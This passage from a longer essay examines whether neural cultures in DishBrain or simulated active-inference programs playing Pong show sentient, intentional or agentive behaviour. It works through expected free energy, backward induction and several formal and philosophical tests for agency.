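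Models built on the free energy principle can be tested against one another, because they predict different activity. One model of a culture might include only the present input, another what usually follows that input, and a third what follows from the culture's own firing. Researchers could compare the models on recordings that were not used to fit them. If the third model best predicted a culture's activity during a game, but lost its advantage when the same culture received pulses that its firing could not affect, that would be evidence of the kind of model that Friston requires of an agent. The comparison should include learning rules with no Bayesian interpretation, because if a simple rule predicted the recordings equally well, there would be no need to assume that the culture models the future.

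## Simulated players and the line between reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Nobody has shown that a neural culture has a model of what its own firing will bring about. A program can be designed to have one, so researchers can let the program play Pong and compare its play with that of the cells. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2025) did this in *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, using their simulations to separate reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour. The thirteen authors include Brett Kagan and Adeel Razi, who both worked on DishBrain. In the paper's 2023 preprint, the group suggests that neural cultures "may exhibit sentient behaviour, but not intentional behaviour".

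### Three ways of choosing an action

Reactive behaviour follows a stored rule that links situations to actions. The preprint's main example is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how good each action is in each situation, without ever predicting what will happen next. The program stores the results in a table or a neural network.

A system shows sentient behaviour, in the technical sense, when it uses a generative model to predict what it will sense under each course of action, u, and gives each a cost, G, the "expected free energy". It then chooses with probability

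P(u) = σ(−G(u))

The softmax function, σ, gives each option a probability proportional to e^(−cost). If one of two options has a cost one nat lower than the other's, the program chooses it 73 per cent of the time.

Intentional behaviour adds a second cost, H, which penalises any step that leads off the path to a specified end state:

P(u) = σ(−G(u) − H(u))

Researchers have used "intentional", "sentient" and "conscious" for much the same ability to consider the consequences of action. In their 2020 essay on the origins of consciousness, Friston and colleagues suggested that simulations with beliefs about those consequences might give a better account of "intentional behaviour". By 2023, such beliefs were enough only for sentient behaviour, and intentional behaviour also required an end state. *Conscious active inference I*, which proposes a quantum model of planning, treats "conscious" and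 "sentient" as synonyms and applies both to agents that bring possible futures into their decisions.

### Risk, ambiguity and a tie

Expected free energy applies the idea of free energy to inputs that have not arrived yet. Leaving out one term for the moment, it is

G(u) = D[Q(o | u), P(o | c)] − E[ln Q(o | s, u)]

where o is the next input, s is the hidden state behind it, Q stands for the program's predictions and P(o | c) for its preferences, written as a probability distribution over inputs. E means the average over what the program predicts. The first term, called risk, measures how far the predicted inputs diverge from the preferred ones. The second is ambiguity. As *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) explains, it measures how unsure the agent would still be, on average, about its coming inputs if it knew which hidden states lay ahead.

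In the simulated game, the program receives input from 30 channels, each on or off, and a miss sets all of them at random. Suppose it must choose between a miss and a hit, its model predicts with certainty that a hit will produce one particular pattern, and its preferences are flat, so that all 2³⁰ patterns are equally preferred. The hit has no ambiguity because its pattern is certain, while the miss has an ambiguity of ln 2 per channel, or 30 ln 2 (about 20.8 nats) in all. Risk measures how far the expected patterns diverge from the preferred ones. It is zero for the miss, because random patterns match flat preferences exactly, and 30 ln 2 for the hit, which always gives the same pattern. Risk and ambiguity add up to about 20.8 nats for each option, so the program has no basis for choosing between them.

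The tie follows from the definition. As Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, sets out, risk plus ambiguity equals

G(u) = −(expected information gain about s) − E[ln P(o | c)]

With flat preferences, the last part of G is the same for every option, and a program that already knows which state will result gains no information by looking. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* makes the same point in another form, that without preferences only expected information gain drives choice. G has no term that penalises unpredictable input for its own sake.

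Several extra assumptions would break the tie in favour of the hit. The figures below are for the same choice, with the assumptions applied one at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of a hit (nats) | Cost of a miss (nats) | Probability of choosing the hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat preferences, known resulting state | 20.8 | 20.8 | 50% |
| In each channel, a 60% preference for the setting that a hit produces | 15.3 | 21.4 | 99.8% |
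| A hit leads to one of four equally likely states with different patterns | 19.4 | 20.8 | 80% |
| No risk where there are no preferences | 0 | 20.8 | All but about 1 in a billion |
| Risk measured over hidden states, with 40 equally preferred | 3.7 | 24.5 | All but about 1 in a billion |

Other researchers have used the last two assumptions as conventions. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent with no preferences about a variable as preferring whatever it predicts, which sets the risk for that variable to zero. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) defines risk over final states instead of inputs.

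The full formula also subtracts a novelty term, the expected information gain about how states produce inputs. Novelty is higher for hits while they are still rare. Once hits and misses are equally familiar, it is slightly higher for misses, because there is more to learn about the exact odds of a channel that switches at random. With the starting values in the Pong program, after 100 visits to each, novelty would be about 0.12 nats higher for a miss than for a hit.

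In the preprint, Friston and colleagues define risk over inputs, describe no preferred inputs for the Pong program, and attribute its play to ambiguity. Missing the ball leads to ambiguous states, which the program avoids because they have a high expected free energy. The top row of the table shows that this explanation is incomplete. Uncertainty about the next state could complete it, but the program's model specifies precisely which state follows which, so little uncertainty should remain once the program has inferred its current state. Novelty may have helped early on, or the software may handle the lack of preferences as the fourth row describes. It matters which explanation is right, because the second row amounts to a preference for hits, and a program with that preference could hardly count as playing without reward.

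The gap also affects the prediction by Kagan and colleagues that cultures would avoid unpredictable input. A system that plans by expected free energy would avoid such input only under one of these further assumptions, and nobody has established which of them, if any, is true of neurons in a dish.

The oddity about risk also appears in working programs. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained simulated agents to cross a three-by-three grid. Agents without intermediate goals came to rate some failing routes as low in risk because they had seldom tried those routes and could not predict where they led. An uncertain prediction spread over several squares is closer to a strong preference for one square than a confident prediction of the wrong square is.

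### Working backwards from a goal

Friston and colleagues calculate H by backward induction, a method from dynamic programming that works backwards from the goal. The program starts with the intended state and lists every state from which one move could reach it. It then lists every state from which one move could reach a state on that list, and continues until a list includes its current state. The number of lists is the number of moves to the goal, and the next move must lead to a state on the second-to-last list.

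Suppose a program is on square 2 of a five-square corridor, intends to be on square 5, and can step left, step right or stay put. It can reach the goal within one move from squares 4 and 5, within two moves from squares 3 to 5, and within three moves from squares 2 to 5. The program is therefore three moves away, and its next move must end on square 3, 4 or 5, which only a step to the right does. The other two moves each receive a large penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of a small number. If that number is 0.001, the penalty is 6.9 nats, and when G is the same for all three moves the program steps right 99.8 per cent of the time.

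The calculation takes little computing power because the program only has to record whether each move is possible, not how likely it is. In one simulation, it looked 64 moves ahead within milliseconds. But the method requires a precise goal, defined as a hidden state in the program's model, and precise knowledge of which states lead to which. A preference about inputs, such as a preference for seeing a white square, goes into G instead.

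### Pong, a maze and the Tower of Hanoi

The easier Pong game took place in a box five squares wide and six high, with a paddle one square wide. The ball moved one square diagonally per step, and the paddle could move one square left or right. A run lasted 512 steps, equivalent to about two minutes. The program without intended states missed every ball until about step 150, then began producing rallies of one to seven hits. In a box eight squares wide and four high, learning took about twice as long and no rally exceeded four hits.

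The researchers then made the moments when the paddle meets the ball into intended states. On the harder board, this program had rallies of four to six after about a minute and played fluently after about three minutes. Part of its advantage comes from the extra time, since the program without goals had only about two minutes on that board. Over comparable periods, the program without goals had rallies of up to four, while the program with goals had rallies of four to six. Each result comes from a single run.

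The geometry explains why the wider box is harder. If the ball turns round at the edge squares, it returns to the paddle's row every ten steps in the small box, never more than two columns from where it last landed. In the wide box it returns every six steps and can land six columns away, so the paddle sometimes has to set off at once and move on every step. A program that considers only the next move reacts too late.

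Skilled play doesn't require foresight. The ball moves one column per step and the paddle can do the same, so once the paddle is under the ball it can stay there. A player that used a table listing the right move for every ball position, ball direction and paddle position would never miss once its paddle had caught up, and by the paper's definitions it would be reactive. Friston and colleagues mention staying under the ball and point out that their program plays differently. Even so, observers can't tell an intentional Pong player from a reactive one by skill alone, and must also examine how the player moves between hits.

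In the maze, the program could sense only whether its current square was white (allowed) or black (disallowed). It explored for 256 steps and visited every square before returning to any, because unvisited squares offered the most novelty. The researchers then gave it a target square. It took a short cut across one black square when its preference for white squares was weak, but went around on a path of about 20 steps when the preference was strong. An intended end state and preferences about the route can therefore shape behaviour together.

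The Tower of Hanoi simulation used four coloured balls on three towers, which allow 360 arrangements. Two programs that had already learned the possible moves each attempted 100 problems, with a limit of 12 moves per problem. The program with an intended state solved all 100, including problems that needed eight moves or more, while the program without one failed every problem that needed five or more.

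The weaker program, described as "without an intended state", still had a goal in the ordinary sense. Its preferences specified what the target arrangement looks like, so it moved towards boards that resembled the target and got stuck when the solution required a detour through boards that didn't. The stronger program had the same target as a hidden state and searched back from it. The experiment compares two methods of pursuing one goal, and under the paper's definitions only the second counts as intentional. Backward induction should produce a perfect score when the program knows the allowed moves and a solution exists, so that result is closer to a check on the software than to a discovery.

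### From the program's play to the culture's

Friston and colleagues argue that the cultures played like the program without goals, which plays short rallies, and never became fluent like the program with goals. On that basis, they write in the preprint that "one might argue" the cultures' behaviour was sentient but not intentional. The evidence is weaker than even this cautious wording suggests.

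Short rallies are poor evidence of planning, since DishBrain chips with no cells had rallies of more than three hits nearly as often as the human cell cultures did. Rally lengths in DishBrain and the simulated game aren't comparable, because their baselines differ. In the small simulated box, a paddle in a random column would hit about one ball in five, or 0.25 hits per miss, whereas DishBrain's empty chips had about 0.87. The researchers did not fit the program to recordings from cultures or compare the two sets of scores statistically.

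The preprint also describes three categories of behaviour but simulates only two. It has no reactive player, so it does not show that a reactive system would play differently from the cultures. A system whose connections strengthen whenever a burst follows a hit could produce modest improvement and short rallies without predicting anything. If reactive and sentient systems are about equally likely to play this way, seeing a culture do so is little evidence that it is sentient rather than reactive.

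Clumsy play does not rule out intention either, and is only weak evidence against it. The program with goals also played badly until it had learned what each state looked like. A system could aim to hit the ball and still miss often because its model was poor or its control of the paddle erratic. The cultures had noisy output and their improvement did not carry over between sessions, so they might never have got past the stage of playing badly. This is no reason to think that cultures have intentions.

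One of DishBrain's conditions, in which misses were followed by silence, offers a slightly better test. Silence is perfectly predictable, so a player that avoided only ambiguity would have no reason to avoid those misses. The cultures in that condition did barely better than the kidney cells, as this account predicts. But the rival idea that bursts strengthen recently active connections predicts the same result, because hits in that condition brought no burst.

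### Built-in knowledge and borrowed goals

Friston and colleagues built the order of the hidden states into their program as a fixed loop of 40. A ball that moves diagonally in a five-by-six box, turning at the edge squares, repeats its path every 40 steps, so the loop already matched the length of the ball's cycle. The program, which they call naive, only had to learn how each state appears on the 30 channels.

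Nobody gave the cultures a precise model of the game like the simulated player's, and their game was less regular. After a miss in DishBrain, a new ball set off in a random direction, whereas the simulated ball stayed on its fixed course. The cells also received only a coarse signal of the ball's position, while the program's input covered every square. The simulation shows that a system with a precise model of an orderly world can learn to play from random feedback in about two minutes, but not whether a culture has such a model or could acquire one.

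The goals came from the modellers too. Friston and colleagues compare specifying the intended states to telling a child what is expected of her. A child can refuse or comply for her own reasons, but the program can do neither. Torresan's team writes that designers must generally specify such an agent's preferences in advance because it cannot learn what it should do, although a few researchers have built agents that learn their preferences. In a reader's comment on Brains' interview with Friston, *AI and Agency*, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that the framework presupposes value and purpose without explaining how they arise. The objection holds for these simulations, which show how a system can pursue a goal once it has one. On the account used here, agency also requires that the goal be the system's own.

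### Reinforcement learning as a rival

In the preprint's introduction, Friston and colleagues claim to show that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. The simulations don't test this, because they compare active inference programs only with one another. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the preprint's discussion, which describes model-based reinforcement learning as selecting actions after simulating possible futures. Such a program chooses actions by their predicted consequences, much as the definition of sentient behaviour requires, so only model-free reinforcement learning is clearly reactive.

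Specialists in active inference describe the boundary as fairly thin. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They also cite a proof that a form of planning by expected free energy maximises reward in problems with a fixed number of steps. According to *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026), active inference differs from the related method of control as inference mainly in treating reward as a prior over outcomes rather than as an additional variable. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference programs often match classical reinforcement learning on its standard tests, and that most practical ones rely on learned models of the world and explicit planning.

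Active inference may still have advantages. It uses a single quantity for both seeking goals and seeking information, so designers don't need to add a separate bonus for exploration. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues for the approach but acknowledges that reinforcement learning also has methods for representing uncertainty and encouraging exploration. Behaviour that looks curious or averse to uncertainty could therefore come from either framework.

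The Tower of Hanoi results distinguish planning from stored habits better than the Pong results do, because a table of good moves for one target is useless for the next. The program with intended states handled new targets without retraining. A culture that did something similar would be hard to describe as merely reactive, but none of the Pong experiments gave a culture a new goal.

The published abstract keeps the preprint's three-way classification but describes what the cultures did more cautiously. In the preprint, neuronal networks "spontaneously learn structured behaviours in the absence of reward or reinforcement". In the version that *Neural Computation* published in 2025, Friston and colleagues write that such networks "reorganize activity to demonstrate structured behaviors" when placed in structured information landscapes. Similarly, "spontaneously learn to play Pong" became "modulated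 activity to improve gameplay". The new sentences mention neither learning nor the absence of reward, which is appropriate because the evidence has not yet ruled out simpler effects of the pulses. The preprint opened by describing sentient behaviour as an emergent property of neuronal networks, whereas the published abstract says that "key definitions" of it "may arise" as emergent properties. The new wording is more cautious but less clear, since people supply definitions.

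### Thermostats, insects, babies and the program itself

Friston and colleagues judge that insects might show sentient behaviour but a thermostat would not, and that mammals might show intentional behaviour but insects would not. They say a baby could not act intentionally "by definition", because it lacks both a precise model of hidden states and a mechanism for specifying intended ones.

A simple thermostat is reactive because it responds only to the current temperature. A more elaborate heating controller might predict how a house will warm under several schedules and choose among them based on the predicted temperatures. That comes close to sentient behaviour in the technical sense, and if the controller also worked backwards from a target of 21 degrees at seven o'clock, it would come close to intentional behaviour. The definitions describe a method of control, which engineers can build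 into household equipment.

The classifications of animals are conjectures, hedged with "might", and the simulations provide no evidence for or against them. To place an insect in the middle category, someone would have to show that it predicts the consequences of its actions but never works back from an end state. A single successful journey to a nest wouldn't establish either, because several mechanisms could guide the insect there.

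Under the technical definition, a program that rearranges four balls on three towers acts intentionally, but a human infant does not. That is acceptable if "intention" means searching a precise model backwards from an exact goal. But people ordinarily say that a baby who reaches for a toy wants it, however vague its model of the world. The technical definition sets a high standard for knowledge but does not require the goal to matter to the system.

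The program also meets the criterion for sentient behaviour more clearly than the culture does. Anyone can inspect its code and find the generative model, the predictions and the calculation of G, whereas for the culture all of these are hypotheses about tissue. Other programs meet the criterion too. *Planning to avoid ambiguous states through Gaussian approximations to non-linear sensors* (Kouw, 2024) simulated a robot that had to travel to the far side of a sensor station which gave poor estimates of its position at close range. Over 100 runs, the version that included ambiguity in its objective took the widest detour, while versions that ignored how ambiguity varied by location lost track of the robot in some runs. This controller chooses its route by predicted sensory consequences, as the definition requires.

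Very small changes can move a program towards such behaviour. Corva compared two simulated agents in a maze with a cue that indicated which arm held the reward. Their models differed only in whether the cue's reliability depended on the agent's position. Both agents first moved towards the arm their prior beliefs favoured, where the cue also happened to be. The agent whose model included this dependence read the cue, revised its belief and switched arms, while the other stayed. Corva concludes that curiosity in agents of this kind depends on how they model their sensors, not on a special objective.

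If the culture's behaviour counts as sentient because it fits the technical definition, so does the behaviour of the Pong program, Kouw's robot and a forward-looking heating controller, and the evidence that each of these fits is stronger. Sentience in this sense is therefore no reason to treat a culture differently from software. Anyone who calls the culture sentient but not the programs must be relying on a further condition, such as living cells, a goal of the system's own or a capacity to feel. They need to defend that condition and give evidence that cultures meet it. A simulation of Pong cannot provide this evidence, because the program plays just as well whether or not it meets the condition.

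## Testing for agency and goals from behaviour and causal structure

Skill at Pong does not show whether a player has the goal of hitting the ball. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed other criteria for agency. Some depend on how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour, some on how the system maintains itself, and some on how it would respond if its actions had different effects. These criteria lead to different conclusions about the same two players: a DishBrain culture that receives feedback after hits and misses, and a program for which Friston and colleagues specified meeting the ball as the intended state.

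### Goals that help an observer to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an agent is a system whose behaviour people can usefully predict by assuming that it has beliefs and goals. An observer who takes this "intentional stance" works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do, and predicts that the system will do it. The observer could instead base the prediction on the laws of physics (the "physical stance") or on what the system's makers built it to do (the "design stance").

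Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the room near the set temperature". A neural network that plays Go is a much clearer candidate for a goal-based description, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and useful. Yet the network may only react to the current position, without looking ahead, so Dennett's intentional stance is far more permissive than Friston's definition of intentional behaviour.

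Assuming that DishBrain's human cultures want to hit the ball does very little to help an observer predict their play. Late in their sessions they averaged 1.129 hits per miss, which means they met roughly 53 per cent of balls, against 47 per cent for chips with no cells. The assumption therefore improves a forecast by about six percentage points. If every ball were independent, an observer would need to see about 360 balls, on average, before the evidence favoured a 53 per cent player over a 47 per cent one by 20 to 1. The assumption is much more useful for the simulated player, because once it plays fluently, anyone who knows its goal can expect it to return most balls.

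The biologist Michael Levin holds that cognition comes in degrees, and that researchers should determine how much a system has by trying different methods of predicting and controlling it. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-wrote, treats this as an experimental question, in which researchers apply tools from cybernetics and the behavioural sciences to an unfamiliar system and see whether they bring a practical advantage. The paper also describes a rival view, that cognition begins only at some threshold, such as a nervous system or the ability to manipulate symbols. Its supporters worry that a looser definition would make almost any self-organising system cognitive.

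Levin's approach suggests a comparison that researchers could run without first agreeing on a definition of agency. They could try to improve a culture's play by rearranging its electrodes, adding drugs or giving feedback. If feedback worked best across many tasks, that would justify treating the culture as a learner. DishBrain's results suggest modest support for treating it this way, since feedback helped but the gains disappeared between sessions. The program again ranks higher, because its operators can specify a new end state and leave it to find the steps.

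*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) places organisms from bacteria to humans on one spectrum of cognition but restricts cognition to living systems, so the spectrum would include a culture of living cells but not a Pong program. Some non-living materials have memory and adapt to stimuli, but on this account they are only precursors, because they neither maintain themselves nor have norms of their own.

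It is also unclear whether a ranking applies to the cells alone or to the cells together with their apparatus. Solé and colleagues discuss slime mould that finds short paths through a maze. The walls limit where the mould can grow, and its growth reinforces the efficient paths that remain, so the route is neither calculated by the mould nor contained in the walls. They class neurons on a chip as a similar hybrid of living matter and engineered structure. In Pong, the electrode layout and the feedback rules play the same role as the maze walls, so saying "the culture plays Pong" may credit the cells with something that the cells and the software achieve together.

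### Norms of the system's own

Describing a system as having a goal can be useful to an observer even if the system has no goal of its own. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) proposes three conditions for genuine agency. It draws on the enactive tradition, which explains minds through the activity by which living things sustain themselves.

The first of the definition's three conditions, individuality, requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, as a cell does when it builds and repairs its membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer, by contrast, form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be a source of activity and not just be moved by outside forces. Energy use is an unreliable sign of this, because a gliding bird steers even though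 the wind supplies nearly all the energy. The third condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate its activity by its own norms. A system that meets all three conditions adaptively regulates its interactions with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Very simple protocells could qualify, and the definition does not require an agent to be alive.

Barandiaran and colleagues defend the individuality condition with a regress argument. If an agent's boundary always depended on an observer, that observer would need a second observer to draw its boundary, and so on without end. The argument supports the conclusion that some agents must define themselves, but it provides no way to recognise one in a dish.

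The DishBrain cultures meet some of these requirements. Each cell maintains its own membrane, and the cells fire without stimulation, so the activity that moves the paddle begins in the tissue. It is less clear whether the whole layer is one individual. The cells grow their own connections, but the researchers decided which patches of cells would control the paddle.

Norms pose the greatest difficulty. A missed ball breaks a rule of Pong that the researchers chose. It does not starve the cells, because the laboratory feeds them and keeps them warm whatever the score. A miss also triggers random pulses, which might violate a norm of the tissue if they disturbed a condition that the cells actively maintain. Neurons regulate their own firing rates, which gives this idea some support. But the condition that the DishBrain team proposed, predictable firing, fits poorly with the team's own entropy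 measurements.

Dependence on a laboratory does not by itself rule out agency. A patient in intensive care also relies on other people for food and oxygen, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that every self-defined individual needs relations with things outside it. On their definition, it matters whether the system's own activity helps to maintain it, and playing Pong does not help to maintain the cells.

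Experimenters could link hits to the cells' survival by building a pump that delivers more nutrients after a hit. It may not matter that they imposed this norm from outside, since no bacterium chose the connection between sugar and survival either. A more serious problem is that the cells might live longer just because the paddle happened to hit more balls. To meet the definition, they would have to regulate their activity in response to how the hits affected them.

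The simulated player fails more clearly, because programmers set its boundary and decide whether it keeps running, however well it plays. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) grounds agency in systems that keep themselves far from equilibrium and have goals in place of equilibria. A marble reaches equilibrium when it settles at the bottom of a bowl, but a cell in equilibrium with its surroundings would be dead. The Pong program computes a route to its end state, but reaching that state does not maintain the program. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a May 2026 symposium, Facal (2026) writes that Barandiaran described current AI as possibly a form of intelligence without agency.

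Other speakers at the symposium were less strict. Clémence Bergerot applied nearly the same three conditions to reinforcement learning and found rudimentary versions of each, although designers supply the goals. Jeff Sebo warned against holding artificial systems to a higher standard than humans, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want. His point weakens the argument that a system's goal cannot be its own if it came from outside the system, but not the argument that nothing is at stake for the program.

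### Calculating the odds that something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two families of descriptions of the same behaviour. A "device" maps what it has just sensed and done to an action, like a reflex. An "agent" chooses the actions that best achieve some goal, with occasional errors. Each family gives the observed behaviour an average probability, M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If the two families start out equally likely, then

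P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The method was tested on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents' possible goals were the balloons, while the devices reacted only to the square ahead and their last move. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. A triangle that wandered for 66 steps to a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the device family explained its route poorly. Purely random movement received a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although neither family predicted it well.

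The observer's assumptions can reverse the result. In one trajectory, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. For the same moves, the odds were around 700 trillion to 1 in favour of the agent family when it allowed a change of goal, and about a trillion to 1 against it when it did not.

A simpler example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose a Pong paddle makes ten moves, five up and five down, and all ten are towards the ball. A goal model, "it is trying to meet the ball but sometimes errs", gives each move a probability of 0.8. A crude reflex model gives each move 0.6. The goal model wins by (0.8 / 0.6)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1, and with even prior odds the probability of a goal is 95 per cent. The result changes when the same goal model faces other reflex models:

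| Reflex model | Probability of the ten moves | Odds in favour of the goal model |
|---|---|---|
| Learns a separate habit for each of ten situations, each seen once | 0.001 | 110 to 1 |
| Moves towards the ball 60% of the time | 0.006 | 18 to 1 |
| Learns one habit for "ball above" and another for "ball below" | 0.028 | 4 to 1 |
| Moves towards the ball 80% of the time | 0.107 | 1 to 1 |

The two rows with learned habits use Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices, which initially treats every move as equally likely in each situation. In the last row, the goal model has no advantage over the better-fitted reflex. The 18 to 1 advantage depends on the player moving towards the ball every time. A player that does so 80 per cent of the time will typically make eight such moves out of ten, and the goal model then beats the crude reflex by only 2.5 to 1.

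To separate the goal from the reflex in the last row, an observer needs situations in which they lead to different moves. More data of the same kind would not help, because there they lead to the same move every time. When a ball is about to bounce off a side wall, a paddle that follows the ball goes one way, and a paddle heading for the landing place may have to go the other. Researchers with recordings of a culture could score only the moves made in such situations. Success on those moves would count against simple following, but not against a larger lookup table that lists the right move for every bounce. If a player using such a table and the simulated planner made identical moves, the calculation would give them identical scores.

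### Adapting when actions have different effects

Any method that considers only what a system actually does can mistake an accident for a goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise this objection against Orseau and colleagues with the example of a rock that is the right size to block a pipe. The rock looks optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They also point out that a system with only a few possible behaviours can already be described so briefly that attributing a goal to it cannot shorten the description. They define agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently.

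The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70 per cent of the time, and choosing left gets it 30 per cent of the time. Left becomes the better choice if the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or if they leave the cheese alone and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to notice the change, will choose left in either case.

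Experimenters change one rule of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is, and hold the others fixed. They let the system experience the new arrangement, then check whether its way of choosing has changed. They can also find out what the system wants for its own sake. If the cheese appears regardless of where the mouse stands, a mouse that wanted only cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

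DishBrain's no-feedback condition comes close to this last manipulation, and cultures in that condition did not clearly outperform chips without cells. There is no sign that the cultures valued hits apart from the feedback that followed them. If anything in the game was a goal for the tissue, the feedback stimulation is a better candidate than the ball.

Whether a system passes can depend on how much of its history counts as part of it. If a heater suddenly began cooling the room, its thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process does pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a program that learned by trial and error and has stopped learning. It may also be true of the grid-world cultures of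 Zhou and colleagues. If the researchers had defined success differently, they would presumably have kept different settings, so the cultures and researchers together would satisfy the definition even if the cultures alone did not.

The simulated Pong player gives a mixed result. If its operators change its intended state, its choices change at once. But its model of the game's order is built in, so if someone swapped its left and right controls, it might keep moving the wrong way, much as the thermostat would.

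Passing the test is inconclusive, because a local rule that strengthens whatever connections stop a stimulus would probably adapt to new controls too, without any model of the future. Failing is also inconclusive for a clumsy system, because the proof that the method identifies agents correctly assumes that they always respond optimally to a change, which no culture comes close to doing.

### Agency relative to a frame

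Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on which variables are included. If the experimenters leave out the cheese, for example, the method may label the mouse's position as what the mouse values. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every part of agency is relative in this way. They use conditions much like those of Barandiaran and colleagues, but treat adaptation as a separate, fourth condition. They claim that applying any of the four requires a further choice that is partly arbitrary, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame.

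The most persuasive part of Abel and colleagues' argument is about goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock can count as wanting to roll downhill. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour, but a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. An observer needs some extra principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals to take seriously. The argument is still philosophical, as Abel and colleagues say, with no exact definition of a frame and no formal proof.

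For the Pong culture, the boundary might surround the cells alone or the cells with the software that reads them. The goal might be to hit the ball, to trigger the burst that follows a hit, or to escape the random pulses. The cultures probably adapt if a change within twenty minutes counts, but DishBrain provides no evidence of changes that last until the next day. Likewise, the simulated player adapts while it is learning but follows a fixed rule once someone freezes its model.

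Some answers are still better than others. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and high relative to the track, and both are facts. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that a self-maintaining system already sets its own boundary. That reply is strong for a single cell but weaker for a layer of cells whose inputs and outputs someone else selected. Anyone who calls a culture an agent should therefore at least say where the boundary lies, which goal is meant and how long a change must last.

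### Two recent measures

Brett Kagan and Adeel Razi of the DishBrain team are among those who reject the idea of frames. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that it makes agency a matter of perspective. They also distrust behaviour as evidence, since the best poker player can lose through bad luck. They propose to classify systems by how they transform their inputs:

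- **Class I** systems react without memory. The output is the input, scaled up or down, plus noise.
- **Class II** systems have an internal state, so earlier inputs affect the response, but the rule that combines them is fixed.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself as a result of their own earlier outputs.

A Class III system responds to an input I according to a rule T, giving the response R = T(I), and a second rule, G, updates T after each response. Kagan and colleagues argue that Class III processing is necessary for agency but not sufficient. They simulated an example of each class and looked for patterns that could identify it. With a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past, a plot of output against input forms a loop, which indicates memory. When they added slow adjustments to the memristor's sensitivity, the loop drifted over time, which indicates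 that T is changing.

The hierarchy is not much use as a filter for the two Pong players. Kagan and colleagues list both biological neural networks and recurrent artificial ones as Class III, and the simulated player probably belongs there too while it is learning. So does the adjusted memristor, which they say does not learn. A neural culture would also qualify before playing any game, because its responses change with its own activity.

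The boundary between Classes II and III is also less objective than Kagan and colleagues suggest. The adjusted memristor follows fixed equations, and it counts as changing its rule only because they treat two of its slow variables as part of the rule, when they could have treated them as part of its state. Any Class III system becomes a Class II system if someone redescribes T as one more internal state that G updates. Abel and colleagues make a very similar point about adaptation. Kagan and colleagues' own examples show the difficulty. They list on/off thermostats under Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, under Class II. In their simulated Class I thermostat, the switching does not depend on the input at all.

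Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, take the opposite approach and start from a demanding idea of agency. They require an agent's actions to come from beliefs and desires, to follow rationally from them, and to be explainable by them. Active inference programs have components that match each requirement, so they propose to profile other systems by fitting such programs to them, as psychiatrists do when they model a patient's symptoms.

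Their worked example measures "empowerment", the amount of control that a system's actions give it over what it senses next:

Empowerment = max I(A; O)

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; O), the mutual information between an action A and the next observation O, over all probability distributions over the available actions. Suppose a simulated animal can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side has cheese and the other a shock, the cue shows which is which, and the animal cannot leave a side once it enters. At first, left and right are equally likely to lead to either, so the animal has only two distinguishable options and an empowerment of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. After it visits the cue, the three actions have three different expected results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If it enters a side without checking the cue, its later actions make no difference, and empowerment is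 zero.

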